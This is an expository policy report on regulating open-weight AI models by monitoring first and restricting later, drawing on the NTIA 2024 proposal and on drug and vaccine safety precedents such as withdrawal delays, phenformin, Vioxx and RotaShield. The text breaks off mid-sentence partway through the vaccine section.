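# Precedents for regulating by monitoring first and restricting later, and what they imply for open AI model weights

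## What does it mean to monitor first and restrict later?

A regulator that monitors first and restricts later allows a product or activity whose dangers are uncertain, watches for signs of harm, and restricts it only if those signs appear. Health agencies do this when they collect reports of side effects from medicines already on sale, and bank supervisors do it when they track lending for the kind of growth that has preceded past crises. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, proposed the same approach for AI models that anyone can download. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised the government to leave such models unrestricted for now and to build the capacity to notice when that should change.

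### Open weights and hosted models

An AI model's core is its weights, a very long list of numbers. When a user types a question, a computer calculates the answer by combining the question with these numbers in a chain of arithmetic. Developers set the weights through training, which means running the model on enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, though the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing.

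A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or another provider controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as hosted, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as downloadable. People often call the second group "open source", but they use the term loosely, since most of these developers don't release their training data and code.

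*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after releasing a model: monitor use, cap the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. Whoever holds the copy can also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on new data, to undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Users without the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has already altered.

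Withdrawing a model after its release may achieve little. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two of the main sites for sharing code and models. Other releases have no central copy to delete, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

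Takedowns still have some effect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the main platforms as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though not to motivated ones. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which should make a legal order more effective. However, platforms enforce takedowns inconsistently. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

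So a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, which Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of open weights. This asymmetry is a reason to keep models closed, but it has to be weighed against the benefits of open weights. They let hospitals run models without sending patient data to an outside company, researchers without large budgets study models' internals, and speakers of neglected languages adapt models that nobody would otherwise adapt for them. NTIA also counted the evidence that open weights produce as a benefit, arguing that a ban in 2024 would have cut off research needed to judge whether a ban was warranted.

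### The NTIA proposal

NTIA was responding to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had asked for advice on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that published weights add to what hosted models and other technologies already pose.

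Under the proposal, the government would first collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging or, where appropriate, compelling audits of models, including closed ones. It would then evaluate the evidence by comparing indicators with thresholds. Finally, it would act, with options ranging from a complete ban on distribution, through licensing before release, to measures that don't restrict the model itself, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters for fraudulent email.

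For each risk it had identified, the government would keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. A leading indicator shows what open-weight models will be able to do but cannot do yet. The most obvious one is the performance of the best closed models, because open-weight models tend to reach the same capabilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions on open weights work best during the runway, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation. The runway is therefore the time the government has to notice a capability, decide on a response and act, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated it at less than a year.

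NTIA admitted that the US government lacked the means to track many of the risks or deal with them effectively, and much of its advice concerns hiring and building that capacity. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released models with the dangerous capability. If the first such model is open, there will be no time to impose a restriction before the capability is openly available.

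### A worked example

An appendix to the proposal applies the method to the risk that AI models let more people build a weapon, and with smaller teams, making an attack by a domestic group more likely. The first indicator is how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to none. The second is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local store. Evaluators would probe leading open and closed models for dangerous assistance, and subject experts would judge how much the models added. The two readings together identify a cell in this grid.

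| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Any | Any | Any | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Any | Any | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light legal burden | Any | Any | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavily regulated | Models | Models | No action | No action |

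Here "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means placing security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain kinds of data. "Any" means the agency may choose among the three.

Suppose the materials come from a specialty supplier and are legally unrestricted. As long as only people with doctorates can use a model to build the weapon, the grid lists one response, restricting the materials. Once a model lets someone with a master's degree build it, restricting models becomes an alternative. Model restrictions appear in 11 of the grid's 16 cells but are the only option in two. In those two, an ordinary person or a hobbyist could build the weapon even though the law already tightly controls the materials, so presumably little else remains to restrict.

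NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the process, without recommending its thresholds, and it would need much more work before it could be used. It sets no deadline, and an agency may look up the relevant cell and still recommend nothing. The grid also doesn't distinguish between readings from closed models and readings from models whose weights are already public. A reading from a closed model is a warning, but once the weights are public, restrictions can affect only later releases.

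### The parts of a monitoring regime

Any regime of this kind needs six parts. The first is an indicator, a quantity or kind of event that a regulator watches because it may reveal a growing risk. The second is a threshold, a level of that indicator, fixed in advance, at which the regulator is to consider acting or to act. Both can go out of date quickly. The 2023 executive order covered models with at least "tens of billions of parameters". Within a year Meta had released Llama 3 8B, which fell outside that definition with 8 billion parameters but beat Meta's earlier 70-billion-parameter model on several tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises policymakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the number. People may also disagree about whether an indicator has reached its threshold. *Capability-Based Planning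 for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points to climate negotiations, where such disputes have blocked joint action.

Someone must then decide and have the legal power to carry out the decision. NTIA assigned the choice to whichever agency manages the risk, but largely left open which law would authorize it to act. It mentioned export-control laws and new legislation from Congress as possibilities, and noted some commenters' view that the First Amendment protects publishing weights.

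The fifth part is a restriction that reduces the harm when imposed. Switching off a hosted model does this. For open weights, whether a restriction works depends on timing. Tse and colleagues concede that if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after its weights are published, only responses in the wider ecosystem remain.

The last part is a way to lift the restriction when the suspicion proves wrong or conditions improve. NTIA's three steps do not explicitly include one. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), a review of plans for federal lands and wildlife, found that US land agencies have sometimes included one. At the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, areas closed to drilling could be reconsidered once the land already drilled had returned to working habitat.

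A trigger is the event or threshold crossing that starts a restriction or a formal decision about whether to restrict. It is binding if the law requires the regulator to act, and discretionary if the regulator need only consider acting. In one case Nie and Schultz reviewed, a federal court approved a plan for salmon in two California river systems because its monitoring, triggers and protective measures were legally enforceable. In other plans they examined, a trigger only made a range of possible measures available. NTIA's proposal is discretionary as worded, since the government "should consider intervening" when indicators meet their thresholds.

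Discretion is defensible because a badly chosen binding threshold will force a bad decision. But discretion also lets an agency put off an unwelcome decision, and Nie and Schultz regard the pursuit of discretion as among the most universal biases of government agencies. They also say that by the time an indicator crosses a legal limit, the resource the limit protects is often already in crisis. They therefore describe earlier "yellow-light" triggers that call for extra protection before the "red light" of the legal limit.

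### Delays and errors

Two intervals determine how quickly a regime responds. Detection delay runs from the start of a harm or risk to the first recorded signal, a signal being information that suggests a possible new harm and justifies an investigation without proving anything. Decision delay runs from the first signal to a restriction in force. Better data shortens the first and may do nothing for the second, which depends on law, politics and argument over the evidence. For open weights the arithmetic is simple. Starting the clock when a closed model gains the capability, a restriction comes in time only if

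detection delay + decision delay < policymaking runway.

With a runway of ten months and a decision that takes eight, evaluators have less than two months to find the danger.

A regime can also err in two directions. A false alarm is a restriction, or a signal in favor of one, when the suspected harm is absent or too small to justify restricting. A missed alarm is a real harm that led to no restriction, or to one that came too late. Lowering a threshold generally reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, so it matters how common each is. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that various writers had presented as needless regulation and checked them against later science. Only four proved to be false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and measures on saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 involved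 real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

Hansen and Tickner counted a restriction as a false alarm only when there was at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, which excludes restrictions based on unresolved suspicions. Four of the 88 complaints of over-regulation met this strict definition, so the result does not show that regulators seldom overreact.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, perhaps unnecessarily, and waiting while serious harm occurs. Some researchers want a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against applying that standard to transparency rules, because those rules produce the evidence these researchers want. NTIA's plan partly accommodates this argument, since it would permit mandatory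 audits well before any restriction.

### Approval before sale, and no regulation

The main alternative to monitoring first is approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* (2024) defines as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator consents based on safety tests. American drug law moved to this model after a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company had shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its taste, look and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. More than 100 people died before federal inspectors had tracked down and collected the last 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

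Approval and monitoring differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under approval, a firm must show that its product is safe enough to sell, while under monitoring the product stays available until the regulator can show a reason to restrict it. NTIA set a high bar for restriction, asking for "significant evidence of risk" before any limit on access to models. Many fields combine the two approaches. Medicines, for example, need approval first and are monitored afterwards. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for the most capable AI models, with authorization before training begins.

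Leaving the technology alone spares developers any regulatory burden and relies on industry and researchers to find and fix problems. NTIA objected that this would also limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed. It also warned that a poorly run monitoring program could cost the public a lot of money without much reducing the risks.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* cautions that learning by watching and adjusting does not suit a problem with a single decision point or an irreversible outcome. Publishing one model's weights seems to have both features. But the decision comes up again with every new model, and people disagree about how much that helps the case for monitoring first.

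### The choice of precedents

Medicines, vaccines, bank capital, pathogen research and industrial chemicals are useful precedents. In each field, public bodies have watched for problems in something already under way, have had at least some means of restricting it, and have left dated records showing how long the warning and the decision took. The fields also differ in how strict their triggers are, who carries the burden of proof, and how far anyone can undo the harm.

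These precedents are not a random sample of regulation, because well-documented cases tend to be those in which something went badly wrong or a regulator acted abruptly. A product that inspectors watched for twenty years without incident gives historians little to write about. The European Environment Agency had the same problem with its first collection of case studies on early warnings. Hansen and Tickner recall that every case in it was a missed warning, and that when the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, no suitable ones emerged. Cases selected this way can show how a regime fails or succeeds and how long each step took, but not how often monitoring catches a danger in time.

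## How long does a drug stay on the market after the first warning?

For medicines withdrawn because of a side effect, the median time from the first published report of that side effect to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for those launched after 1960. But few warnings end in withdrawal, and most of those that prompt any action result in new wording on the label.

### What trials miss

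Before a drug is approved, the company tests it on people, often a few thousand. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug that causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000. The chance that the trials contain even one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%, and doctors could easily attribute a single case to chance. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. A trial with no cases is only weak evidence that the drug is safe, because zero cases among n people is statistically compatible with a true risk of up to about 3/n, which here is one in 1,000.

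Trials are also too brief to catch slow harms and have often excluded elderly people, as the editorial *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety* points out. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, mainly through spontaneous reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm. These reports can go to the regulator or the manufacturer. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on serious and unexpected cases within 15 days, but doctors report voluntarily and many never do.

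The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from drugs to animal food. On March 11, 2026, it began merging the databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces the drug database FAERS. FDA said AEMS would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly and save about $120 million over five years. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* noted that it was unclear how anyone would check the claims in reports published so quickly. AEMS will also miss events that nobody reports. PharmTech (2026) described an FDA warning to Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, over three deaths that the company had not reported, one of them a suicide.

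### From reports to a signal

A count of reports says little by itself. FDA cautions that its database contains duplicates and unverified claims, that a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event, and that nobody can calculate from the reports how often an event occurs. The last problem arises because the database records neither how many people took the drug nor how many injuries went unreported. (Vaccine regulators, who often know how many doses people have received, can compare observed cases with the number expected by chance.)

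Analysts get around the missing denominator by checking whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. The counts below are invented.

| | Liver failure | Any other event | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

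(20 / 1,000) ÷ (495 / 99,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, dividing liver failure reports by reports of other events in each row:

(20 / 980) ÷ (495 / 98,505) ≈ 4.06.

The two ratios nearly agree whenever the event is a small part of all reports, as it is here.

A high ratio based on very few reports may be chance, so analysts add a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the drug and the event were unrelated. Liver failure makes up 515 of the 100,000 reports in the table, so we would expect about 5 of drug X's 1,000 reports to be of liver failure, but 20 are. For each of the four cells, analysts square the gap between the actual and expected counts and divide it by the expected count. The four results add up to a chi-squared of about 43.

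A common rule flags a drug and event when the proportional reporting ratio is above 2, chi-squared is above 4 and there are at least three cases. Drug X meets it easily, but so would a drug with only 100 reports, three of them of liver failure, since its ratio would be 6 and its chi-squared about 12. If two of those three reports described the same patient, the drug would have only two cases and would no longer meet the rule.

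Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to investigate. A database contains many thousands of pairs of drugs and events, and some will cross by chance. Others cross because of the illness the drug treats. *Unveiling the hidden risk of caspofungin*, a study of an antifungal drug, found 81 US reports of septic shock and a proportional reporting ratio of about 21. Doctors give caspofungin to people with serious fungal infections, some of whom would probably have gone into septic shock on any treatment. "Drug ineffective", which isn't a side effect, also scored above 4 in the same data.

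The rule can miss real harms too. Suppose newspapers report that drug X causes nausea, and 2,000 more nausea reports arrive. Liver failure now makes up 20 of 3,000 reports, and the ratio drops to 1.3, below the threshold, although the drug is damaging as many livers as before.

### How long withdrawals have taken

By 2013, regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn at least 462 prescription medicines in one or more countries because of suspected side effects. The median intervals for these medicines were as follows.

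| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal in any country | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(Medians of consecutive intervals don't have to add up.) The middle row is close to what this report calls decision delay. Of the products launched after 1960, a quarter had a delay of eight years or more, and another quarter left at least one market in the same year as the first report.

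A related analysis of 353 products puts the median time from first report to withdrawal at only one year. The age of the drugs probably accounts for much of the difference. More than 100 of the 462 products had been launched by 1950, many of them before governments had much power to withdraw a medicine. In an extreme case, the first death linked to phenobarbital, a sedative, was reported in 1929, but no country withdrew the drug until Sweden did in 1985. Age doesn't explain all of the difference, because the median for products launched after 1960 is still three years. The rest may come from how researchers set the starting date. For the 462 products, they looked for the earliest mention of the reaction, even tracing references in later articles, which lengthens the measured delay.

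Newer drugs have drawn their first reports sooner after launch, but they have not been withdrawn sooner after those reports. Some of the improvement in detection is an artifact, because a list that ends in 2013 leaves out slow cases among recent drugs. A drug launched in 2005, for example, can appear only if it was both reported and withdrawn within eight years.

Even reported deaths do not always lead to a quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 medicines for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left a market within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 (47%) after more than two years. This delay had not consistently shortened over six decades. It averaged 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and 4 years when they occurred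 at normal doses, perhaps because regulators can blame an overdose on how people use a drug.

Drugs withdrawn in one country often stayed on sale in another. Onakpoya and colleagues found 16 products that stayed on some markets after at least two countries had withdrawn them. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole came in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back on the market in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

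These figures are affected by hindsight, because the researchers started with withdrawn drugs and searched backward for the first report. At the time, that report may have been a single case among many others that came to nothing, and the evidence often remained thin. For 79 of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, the case for withdrawal rested on reports of individual patients, and it included randomized trials for only eight. A three-year delay therefore doesn't mean that a regulator ignored proof for three years.

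### What becomes of a typical signal

Tracking signals forward from the time they are published avoids this problem. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risk from its reports database. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listing means that the agency is evaluating a possible risk but has not concluded that the drug causes it. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) traced all 603 signals published from 2008 to 2019 and checked their outcomes as of December 2021.

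The FDA had resolved 413 of them. It took no regulatory action on 91 and acted on 322, and 319 of those actions included a label change. It also issued a public communication for 59. A signal on this list is therefore much more likely to lead to a label change than to a drug's withdrawal.

The published summary gives no median time to resolution, but its counts suggest that the FDA normally takes years to resolve a signal. The FDA had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old (93%), but only 41 of the 204 newer ones. Since the newest signals dated from 2019, most of those 204 had apparently been open for about two years or more. Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency* noted that the 2007 law sets no strict deadline for finishing an evaluation.

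The study also tested how well other evidence supported the FDA's decisions. Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant published research for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but at least one study corroborated the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases. The senior author, Joseph Ross, told Regulatory Focus that the agency documented evidence beyond case reports for few of its actions, though it may have considered other evidence privately. Some of these label changes may be false alarms and others may be correct warnings about harms too rare for anyone to have studied properly, but outsiders can't tell which from the public record.

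### The legal route to withdrawal

An FDA evaluation can end with a new label warning, further studies or a program that restricts how doctors prescribe the drug. Removing a drug against its maker's wishes requires a formal procedure. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, directs the government to withdraw approval if it finds that a drug is unsafe, lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, or won approval through an application containing an untrue statement of material fact. The company first receives notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the drug normally stays on sale in the meantime.

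Withdrawal can be slow even when the FDA no longer believes the original evidence. One example is Tavneos, a treatment for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels that the FDA approved in 2021. The agency's drug center concluded that staff who knew which patients had received the drug had manipulated the main trial's results (FDA, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*). In January 2026 the agency asked the owner, Amgen, to withdraw the drug, but the company had no plans to do so (MedPage Today, *FDA vs. Amgen*, 2026). The FDA issued its formal notice on April 30 (FDA, 2026). *Amgen makes its case for hearing to keep Tavneos* (Moran, 2026) reported Amgen's defense in late July, just before the deadline. US regulators were still considering the matter at the end of August (Wexler, *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*). The formal grounds concern effectiveness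 and honesty, although the FDA had also found fatal liver injuries.

Kansteiner (2026), in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*, reported that the European Union had already formally revoked the drug's authorization in early August.

In Europe, national agencies and the European Medicines Agency screen a shared database of reports for signals. Those that survive an initial check go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, a panel of experts mostly from national regulators. The committee can close the signal, request more data, recommend a label change or support a fuller review called a referral. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* examined signals the committee discussed between 2012 and 2016 and compared those that led to a label update with those it closed without action.

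In an urgent referral, the committee has 60 days from receiving the evidence to make its recommendation. For drugs authorized across the EU, a second committee then has 30 days to give its opinion, and the European Commission issues a binding decision. Meanwhile, a member state can suspend the drug on its own territory if public health urgently requires it. EU law, like US law, requires authorities to act once they find that a drug's harms outweigh its benefits. Neither sets a number of injuries at which they must make that finding, so officials use their judgment to decide when the duty begins.

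### Phenformin and the emergency power

US law allows the Secretary of the health department to suspend a drug's approval immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if the Secretary finds that the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary cannot delegate this decision. No Secretary used this power until 1977.

Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes. It could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Corcoran, the federal judge who reviewed the drug's suspension, gives the chronology in *Memorandum and Order*. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. The manufacturers changed its label in January 1977. On April 22 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the Secretary to use the emergency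 power. The FDA's drug bureau opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6, with hearings due to start in October. The Secretary suspended the drug on July 25.

The bureau had estimated that phenformin caused 0.125 to 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 users, or 4 to 60 deaths a month nationwide. Ordinary proceedings could last another six to twelve months. In the order, the Secretary weighed the severity and likelihood of harm during that period against the risk to patients of losing the drug. The Secretary also considered whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal anyway and whether anything else could protect the public.

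Even the emergency order allowed general sales to continue for 90 days, until October 23, so that patients could change treatment. It also arranged a limited supply afterwards for the few who needed phenformin. The suspension came 94 days after the petition. General sales ended 184 days after the petition and about a year after the advisory committee's vote. At the bureau's rates, between 12 and 180 people would have died during the 90 days if use had continued unchanged.

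Seven doctors and six patients sued. They argued that the hazard could not be imminent because the government had long held much of the data, and that new labeling might have been enough. Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. In his view, a hazard was imminent if serious harm was likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, even without a sudden crisis. On this reading, a slower ordinary procedure strengthens the case for bypassing it. He also denied the government's request to end the lawsuit without a trial, because facts were still in dispute.

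No Secretary appears to have used the power on a drug since. The power can still be useful, because a company facing suspension has a reason to withdraw its drug voluntarily. But the existence of an emergency power is weak evidence that an official will use it readily.

### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how slowly a strong warning can lead to action. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as an arthritis treatment that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. In November 2000, researchers published a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took rofecoxib and half naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group.

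The result could mean that rofecoxib damaged the heart or, as Merck argued, that naproxen protected it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. FDA advisers discussed the result in February 2001, and in April 2002, 17 months after publication, the label was changed to include information about the cardiovascular findings, but the drug stayed on sale. A later trial, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, did include a placebo group, and heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common in people taking the drug. Merck withdrew it worldwide on September 30, 2004, nearly four years after the first trial was published. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

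Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting this risk. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor has little reason to blame the painkiller, and a modest rise in such a common event may barely change a reporting ratio. It took large randomized trials to reveal the danger, and the decisive one was designed to study a different question.

The FDA also had little leverage in negotiating the label, because it could not order Merck to change it. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies, label changes and risk-management programs for drugs already on sale (Racoosin, 2025).

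The law may have sped up safety actions substantially, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined the 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. It measured the time to each drug's first safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or safety communication. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, it found no statistically significant change in that time. The central estimate was a 60% shorter time, but the range of uncertainty ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer.

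Among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That comparison excludes drugs whose problems took longer to emerge. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, only 1.4% of the 560 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, while 14.5% received a new boxed warning.

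### Two recent withdrawals

Ocaliva, a drug for the chronic liver disease primary biliary cholangitis, went through almost every level of warning before it left the market. The FDA approved it in May 2016 because it improved a liver test. According to the FDA, the agency warned in September 2017 of serious liver injury in patients taking the wrong dose, added a boxed warning in February 2018, and restricted use in patients with advanced cirrhosis in May 2021. In December 2024 it reported serious injuries in patients without cirrhosis, who were thought to be at lower risk.

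A clinical trial after approval supported the same conclusion. Among lower-risk patients, 7 of 81 on Ocaliva needed a liver transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo, according to Tablets & Capsules' *Intercept Pulls Liver Disease Drug from U.S. Market*. The numbers are small, but the drug was supposed to prevent liver transplants. The manufacturer withdrew it in September 2025 at the FDA's request, eight years after the first warning. In *Intercept Withdraws Ocaliva*, the company maintained that the evidence supported the drug's use in suitable patients.

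Tazverik, a cancer drug approved in 2020, left the market much faster once there was decisive evidence against it. Doctors already knew that it could cause new blood cancers, which had occurred at a rate of 1.7% when it was approved. FDA reported that in a later randomized trial, 18 of 318 patients taking the drug had developed such cancers by March 6, 2026, while none in the comparison group had. The committee monitoring the trial recommended that all patients stop taking it. On March 9, Ipsen (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the drug from all its markets.

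The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. Ocaliva's early cases came from spontaneous reports about people whose livers were already failing, so each injury had another plausible cause. Tazverik's trial had a comparison group and a committee responsible for looking for safety problems and recommending a stop if it found them. The manufacturer also agreed to stop.

### When a slow withdrawal is justified

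Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that some of the deaths linked to the drugs in their study were avoidable, and want regulators to investigate deaths faster and consider early suspension. The main objection is that withdrawal can also harm patients who do well on a drug, because the alternatives may be worse or nonexistent. The phenformin plaintiffs made this argument, and the judge said that the potential harm to patients gave him the "greatest concern" of all the injuries they alleged. Regulators often try to reduce this harm. When Canada decided to remove Tavneos, Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* told doctors not to start new patients on the drug but kept it available to existing patients until May 22, 2027.

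A label change lets doctors avoid prescribing a drug to the patients it is most likely to harm. It suits drugs with large benefits and rare harms. In November 2026, the FDA required 12 drugs in the family that includes Ozempic to carry a warning about a rare eye condition (Coffey, 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*). Withdrawing the drugs would have taken diabetes and obesity treatment from a great many people to prevent a small number of injuries.

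Labels are also easy to correct. In 2008 and 2009, after reports of suicidal behavior and other psychiatric problems, the FDA required warnings for the smoking-cessation drug Chantix and ordered a randomized trial. The trial of about 8,000 people found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events, and the agency removed the boxed warning in 2016. The warning may have discouraged some smokers from using an effective treatment, but the drug stayed available throughout.

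This defense works only if the label changes what doctors and patients do. The Secretary judged in 1977 that phenformin's new label would not reduce its use quickly enough. The British supplier of troglitazone, another diabetes drug, withdrew it in December 1997 because of liver damage, while the United States kept it on sale with instructions to test patients' livers more often. American sales ended in March 2000, after further deaths. With Ocaliva, too, each new restriction addressed the patients already known to be at risk, and serious injuries were later discovered in others.

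## Why have vaccines been suspended within days on a handful of cases?

Vaccines go to healthy people, often millions within weeks, and the authority that recommends a vaccine can usually stop recommending it without first proving it harmful. Withdrawn medicines, by contrast, have typically stayed on sale for years after the side effect was first reported. The five vaccine suspensions below each followed 6 to 54 reported cases. The final decision took days or weeks, although the first warnings were sometimes months old.

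| Vaccine | Suspended | Reported cases | Vaccine given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, US | December 16, 1976 | 54 | More than 40 million people |
| RotaShield, US | July 15, 1999 | 15 | About 1.5 million doses |
| AstraZeneca, Germany | March 15, 2021 | 7 | About 1.6 million doses |
| Johnson & Johnson, US | April 13, 2021 | 6 | More than 6.8 million doses |
| Ixchiq, US | August 22, 2025 | 32 | About 53,400 doses worldwide |

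The harm turned out to be real in all five cases, though regulators still disagree about how much Ixchiq's matters.

### Swine flu, 1976

After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate almost the whole population against a new strain of swine flu. Injections began on October 1, 1976. By mid-December doctors had reported 54 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze, according to Hour Detroit's *The Way It Was*. The government suspended the program on December 16.

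Guillain-Barré syndrome also occurs without any vaccine. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a normal rate of 0.81 to 1.89 cases per 100,000 people a year, which would produce roughly 37 to 87 cases among 40 million people in any six weeks. A count of 54 was therefore weak evidence by itself. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, by the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) at the time, describes how leading epidemiologists argued over whether the cases exceeded the normal number and, if so, whether that was only because doctors were looking harder for them. Most concluded that there was an excess. Because swine flu was not spreading, the vaccine had no immediate benefit to offset even a small risk.

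A nationwide search then found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reported that 532 of them had recently received the vaccine. Researchers later put the risk at 7.6 times the normal level, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Hansen and Tickner counted the US response to swine flu as a false alarm because the pandemic never came, but the alarm about the vaccine was correct.

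### RotaShield and the expected number of cases

RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea. In trials before the FDA licensed it in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The label mentioned the possible risk, and CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

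The first case reached the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of suspected vaccine injuries, in December 1998. By July 7, 1999, there were 15. To judge such a number, analysts calculate how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine:

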